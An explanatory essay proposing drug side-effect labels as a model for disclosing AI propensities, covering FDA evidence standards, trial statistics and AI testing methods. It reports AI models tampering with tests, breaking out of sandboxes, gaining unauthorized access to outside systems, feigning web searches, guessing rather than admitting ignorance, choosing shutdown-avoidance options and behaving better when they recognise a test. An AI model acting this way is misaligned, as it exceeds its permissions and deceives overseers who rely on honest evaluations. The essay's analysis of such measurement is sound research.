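# Drug side-effect labeling as a model for disclosing AI model propensities

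## Drug labels, side effects and model propensities

Drug side-effect labeling requires manufacturers to tell doctors and patients what harm a medicine can do and, where the evidence allows, how often that harm occurs. In the United States, the manufacturer writes the label and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to publish comparable information about their models, such as how often one deceives a user in a test or takes an unauthorized action, but no agency approves those figures. Some researchers have proposed the drug label as a pattern for AI disclosure. Judging that proposal requires knowing how a drug label is produced and what a company has to show before a side effect is listed.

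### Who writes the label, and what it restricts

"Label" here means the prescribing information, a long document for health-care professionals, not the sticker on the bottle. A company drafts the label and submits it with its trial data when it applies to sell a drug. An FDA team reviews the draft, asks for more data where a statement needs support, and trades edits with the company, usually over several rounds. The team typically includes physicians in the relevant specialty, toxicologists, statisticians and experts on medication errors. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines*, the agency does not approve the drug if the two sides cannot agree on the text, so a company cannot sell the drug with a softer warning than the FDA will accept.

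The text keeps changing after approval. The company must revise it when new information makes it inaccurate, false or misleading, and the FDA can order a change when it learns of a new serious risk. (Whether the agency's approval also shields a company from state lawsuits, a question lawyers call preemption, is a separate fight.)

The label also limits what the company may claim. An indication is a use for which the FDA has approved the drug, and for most drugs each indication needs substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. The company may not suggest other uses elsewhere in the label. The federal regulation *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug*, published in the eCFR, also prohibits a promotional tone. Advertisements generally may not make numerical claims about a new drug's safety unless the FDA has approved those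 claims as part of the labeling, according to the federal rule reprinted in LegalFix's *Prescription-drug advertisements*.

Doctors are under no such restriction, and they do prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never approved. When an unapproved use is common and carries a clinically significant risk, the FDA may require the label to warn about it and to state that the drug's safety and effectiveness for that use have not been established. So a label can cover some of the ways people actually use a product, as well as the uses its maker intended.

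### The safety parts and the evidence behind them

An adverse event is anything harmful that happens after a person takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. An adverse reaction is an adverse event that there is some basis for believing the drug caused. If a man has a heart attack after taking a new allergy pill, he has had an adverse event, but it counts as an adverse reaction only if there is some reason to believe the pill caused it.

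The FDA changed the definition of "adverse reaction" when it redesigned the label in 2006, to make that part of the label more useful to practitioners, according to the Federal Register's *requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* (2006). Labels use the term more loosely than the rules for drugs still under investigation do. For those drugs, the eCFR's *IND safety reporting* reserves "adverse reaction" for events the drug caused, and uses "suspected adverse reaction" where there is only a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause.

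The Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 201.57, 2017) sets the evidence rules for each part of the label. The safety material starts with the boxed warning, printed in bold inside a black border at the top of the document. The FDA may require one for a serious hazard, particularly one that can lead to death or serious injury. Clinical data ordinarily have to support the warning, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough where no clinical data exist.

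In the FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a guidance document for companies and reviewers, the agency describes three situations that ordinarily call for a box:

- The drug can cause a reaction so serious, in proportion to its benefit, that a doctor has to weigh it before prescribing.
- The drug can cause a serious reaction that careful use would prevent or lessen, for instance by choosing patients well or monitoring them.
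- The FDA approved the drug only with restrictions on who may distribute or use it.

None of these is about how certain the causal link is. A drug can carry a boxed warning for a reaction not yet seen in anyone taking it. If a class of drugs poses a serious risk to a developing fetus, the FDA would usually put the warning on every drug in the class, including those with no recorded cases.

Contraindications, the next safety section, require the strongest evidence. They are situations in which a doctor should not use the drug because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The regulation limits the list to known hazards, not theoretical ones. For example, if nobody has demonstrated severe allergic reactions to a drug, the company should not list allergy as a contraindication. If a drug has no known contraindications, the section must read "None." Under FDA guidance, a reaction that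 doctors have observed should ordinarily have a well-established causal relationship to the drug. A reaction that nobody has observed can also qualify if the drug's pharmacology makes it highly likely or animal studies raise substantial concern, but the company must then state on the label that the reaction is only anticipated.

The warnings and precautions section covers reactions that are serious or that would otherwise affect how a doctor prescribes the drug or looks after the patient. It has a lower standard of evidence, which is also the standard most obviously relevant to AI. The company must add a warning as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between the drug and the hazard. The regulation explicitly requires this even if causation has not been proven. This makes sense because proving that a drug causes a rare harm can take years, and people keep taking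 the drug in the meantime.

What counts as reasonable evidence? The FDA guidance offers seven factors:

1. how frequently people report the event;
2. whether it occurs more often in the group taking the drug than in the comparison group of a controlled trial;
3. whether the risk rises with the dose;
4. whether the event fits what pharmacologists know about the drug;
5. whether the timing fits;
6. whether the problem stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient resumes it (doctors call this dechallenge and rechallenge);
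7. whether related drugs cause the same thing.

The agency does not weight these factors or set a minimum score. The FDA's *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) lists nearly the same seven for deciding whether there is "some basis to believe" that the drug is responsible, which sounds like a weaker test. On paper, then, the two thresholds are close. Whether a reaction moves from the general list to the warnings seems to depend mostly on how much it matters to the patient, which also depends on the disease. Nausea from a hay fever pill may deserve a warning when the same nausea from a cancer drug would not.

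A warning should also be practical. The FDA recommends including a numerical estimate of the risk, the factors that raise it, and steps to reduce it, when these are known and relevant to a clinical decision. It tells companies to avoid phrases like "use with caution", which don't help a doctor decide what to do.

The adverse reactions section comes last and describes the drug's side effects as a whole. It lists findings from clinical trials separately from those made after the drug went on sale, because the two kinds of evidence support different claims.

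The trial list gives rates, normally next to the rate in patients who took a placebo or another drug. If 12% of patients on a drug report headaches, the drug probably causes few of them if 11% of the placebo group also report headaches, but most of them if only 2% do. The FDA guidance advises companies to compute these rates from all reported events of a given type, rather than only those that investigators blamed on the drug, because investigators' judgments add bias. The list normally omits reactions that were at least as common with the placebo as with the drug. Some patients in a large trial of elderly people will have heart attacks whatever the drug does, so heart attacks belong on the label only if there are more than expected. But liver failure is so rare in people not taking drugs that one or two cases can justify an entry.

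Trials run under widely varying conditions, so a reader cannot directly compare even good side-effect rates for one drug with those for another, and the rates in ordinary practice may differ. The FDA recommends that labels include a standard caveat to this effect before listing the side effects seen in trials.

The postmarketing list draws on spontaneous reports, which patients, clinicians or companies submit unsolicited when they suspect a reaction. It usually gives no rates, because nobody knows how many people took the drug or how many reactions went unreported. The recommended caveat for this list includes this explanation and a warning that it is not always possible to establish that the drug caused the reaction. Companies also usually leave out the number of reports, since it soon goes out of date. If the two lists were merged, a reader could easily mistake a few reports for a measured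 frequency.

The FDA advises against listing every reported event on a drug label, saying that this buries the information a doctor needs. It also discourages words such as "rare" and "well-tolerated", and prefers a stated range, such as fewer than 1 in 500.

### What an AI model can do and what it tends to do

The closest equivalent of a side effect in an AI model is a propensity, meaning how readily the model behaves in a certain way under stated conditions. Researchers distinguish this from a capability. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried, and it can have the capability without any tendency to use it.

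A company might give an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering in text) a faulty program and ask it to work until all the automated tests pass. The agent could repair the fault, or it could rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes them. One clear success is enough to show that the agent is capable of rewriting the tests. To measure its propensity to do so, a tester has to run the task many times, count how often it happens, and state the conditions. To use invented numbers, the agent might tamper with the tests in 20 runs out of 100 when the fault is hard and the instructions don't mention changing the tests, and in 1 run out of 100 when the instructions forbid it. Both rates would be correct, but either would mislead a buyer who took it for a fixed property of the model.

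*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal with other organizations' agents, points out that a tester often has to simulate those other agents, and the simulations may not match the real ones. In open environments, the mix of agents also keeps changing after the test, so an old estimate becomes outdated. The less a company knows about the conditions in which its agent will work, the more it has to rely on assessing what the agent is capable of, which limits the usefulness of any propensity label. This limit resembles the FDA's caveat about trial rates, though a drug's patients probably change more slowly than an agent's surroundings.

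Methods for measuring propensities are also new. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), AI evaluation has focused on capabilities and neglected propensities because it lacked a proper formal model of them. The paper supplies one that includes the standard model of ability as a special case. In the related method of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), testers use system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, to push it along a scale from −3 to +3. They then score its answers against an interval marked for each test question and estimate where the model sits on the scale. An interval suits a tendency because a model can have too much or too little of it. For example, an agent can be reckless, or so cautious that it is useless. The traits studied include risk aversion and introversion, so "propensity" is a broader category than "side effect", which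 would not cover a trait like introversion that needs no warning.

Developers that publish propensity results usually do so in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests, risks and known faults. This is the closest AI counterpart to a drug's prescribing information, and like a drug company, the developer writes it. But no regulator or other outside party has to approve the wording before the model is released. The developer decides which behaviors to test, under what conditions, and which rates to publish. There is also no equivalent of 21 CFR 201.57 to set how much evidence a warning needs, or how much would oblige a developer to add one.

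### The proposal for health-care AI

The comparison has been worked out most directly in medicine. In *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health*, a 2024 commentary in Nature Computational Science, Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT argue that AI systems in health care should carry "responsible use" labels modeled on those for prescription drugs. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi said that doctors already rely on things they do not fully understand, including acetaminophen, whose mechanism remains unclear, and MRI machines, which they could not repair. They can do so because agencies certify drugs and devices for specific uses and someone monitors them afterwards. Much of this oversight does not apply to predictive models and chatbots.

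Most of the headings she uses are familiar from drug labels. Approved usage corresponds to a drug's indications. "Ingredients" means the data that went into the model, and "completed studies" means the evidence on how it performs. Potential side effects, warnings and precautions, and adverse reactions keep their names. She also wants a label to list unapproved usage, for which drug labels have no general section. She does not mention boxed warnings or contraindications in the interview.

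For a model that predicts a single outcome, Ghassemi considers when and where the training data was collected most important. A hospital should know whether the data covers the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical practice was unusual, and where it came from, because models tend to perform worse in new locations. With these facts, a user can reasonably guess how well the model will perform locally.

For generative models, which produce text or other content and can take on many tasks, Ghassemi also wants the label to be explicit about how the model is to be used, because knowing when and where it learned reveals little about how it will behave on a task its developer never tried. Her example is a model that reads a patient's clinical notes and suggests billing codes. Its developer could test it on that job and disclose that it overbills for some conditions and under-recognizes others. Nothing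 in the software would stop a hospital from then using the same model to decide which patients see a specialist, and the billing tests would be a poor guide to the result. The approved-use heading is meant to deal with this, and it works for the billing tool because the developer had one job in mind. The heading is much harder to fill in for a general-purpose model, which can be put to many tasks and is not sold for any defined use.

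Ghassemi proposes that developers and deployers write the first version of the label, using established frameworks, and that somebody validate its claims before the system goes into use. In health care, she suggests that agencies of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, could be involved. A model that nobody intends to use in practice would need only the disclosures of a good research paper. She also expects labels to improve the models, because developers who must disclose their training data will choose it more carefully. A developer would not want to admit, for instance, to having trained a model only on conversations with male chatbot users. This is plausible, but she does not test it. She also does not say what should happen if the validators reject a claim. In the case of drugs, the FDA can refuse approval, and much of the label's force comes from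 that power.

Others in medicine have made a similar comparison. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a qualitative study from a European research network, calls for mandatory documentation like the leaflet that comes with a medicine. It points to model cards, short documents that report how a trained model performs under various conditions, but notes they are not yet widely used.

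The FDA has also considered labels for some medical AI devices. *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI agents in heart medicine, describes a January 2026 webcast on labeling AI-enabled cardiac devices. Research presented there found that telling patients about such things as regulatory approval, device performance, clinician oversight and AI's added value raised their trust by 14% to 19% and their willingness to use the devices by 13% to 18%. Most of this information is reassuring, but a side-effect label also has to give people reasons to hesitate.

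## Controlled tests before release

Drug companies measure side effects before a drug goes on sale by giving some volunteers the drug and others a placebo or another treatment, then counting the health problems in each group. AI developers also test their models before release, and testing a model is far cheaper because a developer can run it thousands of times overnight. But a model has no obvious placebo, and a few thousand runs are a tiny sample of its eventual use. Unlike a patient's liver, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

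### How a trial produces a side-effect rate

A side-effect rate is the number of events divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they were counted. To find out how much of the rate the drug causes, a company also needs a comparison group.

Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 volunteers to a new drug and 1,000 to a placebo (the numbers are invented). Over 12 weeks, 120 people on the drug (12%) and 90 on the placebo (9%) report nausea. People feel sick for many reasons, and random assignment spreads those reasons about evenly across the groups, so the best estimate of the drug's own effect is the difference, 3 percentage points. That is about 30 of the 120 cases, though nobody can tell which 30. A reader who saw only the 12% would think the drug causes four times as much nausea as it does.

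The 3-point difference is uncertain. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 0.3 to 5.7 points. With only 200 people per group and the same percentages, the interval would have run from about −3 to 9, and the trial would not have shown that the drug causes any nausea.

Counting people is a good enough measure of exposure when everyone takes the drug for the same length of time. Otherwise, companies often divide the number of cases by the total time patients spent on the drug. By that measure, ten cases among 1,000 people who each took a drug for a month is a rate 12 times as high as ten cases among 1,000 people who each took it for a year.

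US labels warn against comparing rates from different drugs' trials because the trials may have been run differently. Suppose a rival drug's trial found nausea in 8% of patients on the drug and 5% on placebo. The rival looks gentler than the first drug, which had a rate of 12%, but each drug raised the rate by 3 percentage points over placebo. The first drug's investigators may have given patients a checklist of symptoms, which turns up more complaints in both groups, while the rival's investigators waited for patients to complain. Subtracting the placebo rate helps correct for this, but the trials may still differ in dose or in how sick their patients were.

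### The European frequency bands

European labels sort side effects into five bands defined in the European Commission's guideline on product information. The last column below applies the same bands to a model that people run 10 million times a day, where a run is one complete task or conversation.

| Band | Share of patients | Bad runs per day at 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 1 million or more |
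| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1,000 |

Companies use "not known" when the data don't allow an estimate. The bands reflect the raw rate among people on the drug, without subtracting the placebo rate, so the nausea in the first example would be "very common" at 12%, though the drug's own 3 points would only be "common". (Whether patients understand these words the way regulators define them is a separate problem.)

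The bands suit a patient deciding whether to take a pill, who mostly cares about their own risk. They suit a model less well because a bad run can hurt people other than the user, and the developer is responsible for all the runs together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that one kind of overreach, taking unwanted actions to finish the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That rate would be "very rare" on a European drug label, but at 10 million outputs a day it could still mean hundreds of cases.

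### What a clean test can rule out

Testers often find no bad runs. This result puts an upper limit on the true rate, which could still be above zero.

Let p be the true chance that a run goes wrong. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The ceiling is the value of p at which a completely clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

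(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a test that finds no instances of an effect in n cases. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 20.

The European guideline applies this rule when doctors report a reaction to a drug already on sale that no trial patient had. If 3,600 patients took the drug in trials, the ceiling is 3 in 3,600, or 1 in 1,200, so the company should call the reaction "rare" rather than "very rare". Drug trials are usually too small to give a much lower ceiling. The international guideline ICH E1 suggests that about 1,500 people take a drug before approval if it is for long-term use in a condition that is not life-threatening. If none of them has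 a particular reaction, it could still affect up to 1 patient in 500.

For a model with no bad runs in 1,000 tests, the ceiling on the rate of bad runs is 0.3%. At 10 million runs a day, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 30,000 bad runs a day. To lower the ceiling to one bad run a day, the developer would need 30 million clean test runs, as many as all its users make in three days.

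This calculation assumes that the test runs are a random sample of real use, which they usually aren't. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that developers mostly test on prompts written for the purpose, synthetic scenarios, or real conversations chosen for their difficulty. Difficult prompts can make a behavior look more common than it is in ordinary use. A narrow set of prompts can miss the behavior altogether, and then the 0.3% ceiling holds only for the kinds of prompt the testers thought of.

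The runs also have to be independent. A thousand runs could consist of 50 scenarios repeated 20 times each. If the model's behavior depends mainly on the scenario, the developer has effectively run only 50 tests. The ceiling is then 3/50, or 6%, which would allow 600,000 bad runs a day.

Testers may also miss some bad runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built an automated monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and warned that its counts were lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. If a monitor catches 80% of bad runs, the ceiling on the rate of bad runs after 1,000 apparently clean runs rises from 0.3% to about 0.375%, or 37,500 bad runs a day. This correction is small compared with the one for repeated scenarios, but it grows quickly if the model gets good at hiding what it does.

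Finally, the tested product has to be the one people use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that the company applies in production, so the results may well be worse than what customers see. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to learn about the model itself, but it doesn't give a rate that could go on a label for the finished product.

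### The rates developers and testers now report

Developers do publish propensity rates. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to system card figures that Help Net Security (November 2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

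Chance could hardly explain the gap between 39% and 3.1%, even if Anthropic had used only 50 scenarios per model. But a tester would need something like 120,000 independent scenarios per model to reliably distinguish 3.1% from 3.3%. With 1,000 each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 points, more than seven times the difference itself. A buyer should treat the two newer models as tied on this test.

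The 3.1% is also a rate per scenario in a sandbox that Anthropic had made easier to escape, so it doesn't mean that 3.1% of customers' tasks will end this way. The weakened sandbox is a bit like an unusually high dose, which makes a reaction common enough to study but doesn't show how often it happens at the usual dose.

The firm Artificial Analysis measures a more ordinary fault, how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly on AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge. The earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) put the rate at 50% for Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Because one tester put the same kind of question to models from several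 companies, the comparison is closer to a single trial of several drugs than to a set of separate trials. It is still imperfect, because the models ran at different effort settings (Astra and Opus at maximum, Carbon at high).

This rate is easy to misread because its denominator includes only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Suppose one model can answer 90 out of 100 questions and guesses wrong on half of the other 10, while another can answer 50 and guesses wrong on a tenth of the other 50. Their guessing rates are 50% and 10%, yet each gives 5 wrong answers. The rate is a fair measure of the tendency to guess, but someone choosing a model to look up facts would also need to know how many questions it can't answer.

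Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of an AISI cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. That is 21%, but with only 43 runs, the 95% interval is roughly 11% to 35%. Reporting "9 of 43" is more useful than reporting "21%" alone, because readers can work out this uncertainty from the count. The test conditions also matter, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off.

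A very large denominator can make a rate look better than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, which found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. That is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. But the search was deliberately broad, and its first-stage scan found signs of internet access in only a small fraction of the transcripts. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have had internet access, and it found three of the four incidents. That is about 1 in 47,000, a rate about 2,500 times as high. The smaller denominator is much closer to exposure in a drug trial, which counts only patients who took the drug because no one else could have a reaction to it.

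### Finding a comparison group for a model

A drug trial's placebo group shows what happens without the drug. Tests of an AI model have no exact equivalent because they can't be run without the model, but developers can make other comparisons that serve part of the same purpose.

Controlled tests before release most often compare a new model with an earlier one. The Opus 5.5 system card does this throughout. It reports that the model's election-integrity results were slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error, and that Opus 5.5 performed as well or better on every test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Customers can use these comparisons to see whether upgrading makes things worse. The method resembles a drug trial that uses an older drug instead of a placebo, and it has the same weakness. If both drugs make 12% of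 patients nauseated, the trial finds no difference, and a careless reader may conclude that neither causes nausea.

A developer can also run the same model on a harmless version of the scenario. In the earlier example, an agent can either fix a faulty program or tamper with the tests. In the harmless version, the program has an easy fix, so the agent has nothing to gain by tampering. If an automated grader flags 12% of runs in the original version and 9% in the harmless one, only 3 percentage points are due to the incentive to tamper. The other 9 may be grading errors, or edits that the agent makes even without that incentive.

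Testing a model on two versions of a scenario that differ in only one detail is probably the closest thing AI testing has to a placebo comparison. In one way it is better, because a drug company usually has to compare different people, while a developer can run the same model through both versions as many times as it likes, with no memory carried between runs. Someone does have to design the second version and make sure that nothing else about the scenario has changed.

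For some purposes, the model would best be compared with a person. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle its accounts will want to know how often its bookkeepers make the same kind of mistake. This comparison would tell the company what it stands to gain or lose by switching, though it wouldn't isolate what causes the model's behavior.

### Forecasting behavior too rare for a test to catch

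The rule of three treats all clean runs alike. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to producing a bad answer.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. If a model answers the same query 500 times and shows the behavior twice, the elicitation probability is 0.4%. A tester who ran the query only once would almost certainly have missed the behavior.

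Most queries are very unlikely to elicit the behavior being tested, and much of the risk comes from the few that are most likely to. More use brings more unusual queries, so the worst of 100,000 queries will probably be more likely to elicit the behavior than the worst of 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that this probability grows in a regular pattern as the number of queries increases, which lets them estimate it for a large deployment from a much smaller test.

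Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step, it will be about 2.67 for the top 1 in 10,000 queries and 1.78 for the top 1 in 100,000. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would then produce the behavior about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

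They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. They extend the line to estimate the score for the top 1 in n queries, then convert that score back into a probability. They assume the relationship is a straight line, which extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, partly supports. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, one of which, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this scale.

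From the line they forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries above some danger threshold, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is bad. If the individual elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, that last chance is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one bad answer can be large even when each query carries little risk. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong, it is about 63%.

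The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of estimates were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It fits a bell-shaped curve to all the scores, while the researchers' method fits a line to the highest ten.

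For safety, it matters a lot which way a forecast errs. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, while the simpler method did so 72% of the time. In forecasting the share of queries above a danger threshold, the simpler method was off by three to four orders of magnitude and the Gumbel method by less than one.

They also tested the forecasting method on something closer to a propensity. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that set a model up as an assistant in various fields and with different personalities, then gave it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecast of the highest probability of picking the bad option was off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above one half, the error was 0.14. That is decent for forecasting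 something not yet observed, though a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it does as an agent.

The method also depends on just ten data points, so a lucky or unlucky test can skew the result. The deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the tests, but going from 1,000 test runs to 10 million queries in a day is a 10,000-fold increase. The researchers expect the line to continue that far, but they haven't checked. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't show what happens when users make new kinds of requests.

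Williams and colleagues at OpenAI worked on that last problem. They took anonymized ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the bad replies, and their rate became the forecast for the new model. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations and compared the two rates. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the rates in real conversations, much as a drug company registers its analysis plan before a trial.

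Over three releases, the forecasts tracked the real rates well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For the kinds of forbidden content whose rate had changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than simply assuming the new model would behave exactly like the old one. It was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

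The largest forecasting error was for a behavior the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. On a European drug label, that difference would move a side effect from "very rare" to "rare". The researchers traced most of the error to differences between their test setup and the real product, and they estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

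An error like this is embarrassing, but disclosing it is the part of the method that most resembles a drug label. A developer that publishes a forecast before release and the measured rate afterward gives readers a way to judge its next forecast. Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data.

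These tests can't reliably detect the rarest harms. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the rule of three, even if a simulation of that size showed no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 30 in 10 million conversations.

### When the model recognizes the test

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the investigators know who is taking the drug. Patients who expect nausea are more likely to report it, and investigators who expect it are more likely to look for it. Blinding keeps these expectations the same in both groups, so they mostly cancel out when the company subtracts one group's nausea rate from the other's.

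Patients in a blinded drug trial know that they are in a trial but not which group they are in. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is therefore a different problem from a patient knowing their group. If the model behaves better as a result, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves, and there may be no comparison group with the same bias that could be used to correct the estimate.

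Current models very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from almost nothing to near the level of US models.

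The 96% includes every case where the model considered the possibility, even if it didn't act differently. Anthropic uses a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the published rates.

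Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable the tests are. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Drug researchers sometimes run a similar check at the end of a trial by asking patients to guess which group they were in, and few people would call the trial blind if nearly all of them guessed right. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, presumably because everything except the final reply came from real users.

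A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In a talk summarized in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that covert harmful behavior increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also report, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

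A small experiment from November 2026 suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the previous version's, Fable 5.1's, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is still relevant to the sandbox results because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

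OpenAI has contrary evidence. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but giving it a purpose for the test changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

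The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added told the model both that it was being tested and that the test was measuring its behavior, which comes close to revealing the test's purpose. If the findings are compatible, a model will look safer than it is when it guesses the purpose correctly and may look worse than it is when it guesses wrong. The error could be large in either direction.

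This makes the fall from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 harder to interpret. Comparing the two models would cancel out the effect of awareness only if both were equally suspicious and reacted in the same way. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the newer model recognizing the test. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Opus 5.5 scored lower than Mythos 5.2 on Anthropic's measure of awareness and had nearly the same sandbox rate. That evidence is weak, though, because the awareness scores come from a different set of tests.

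A developer could reduce the uncertainty by running each scenario with and without an obvious sign that it is a test and publishing both rates, as peralice did on a small scale. It could also report, next to every propensity rate, how often the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested. These steps would miss any awareness that the developer can't detect, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

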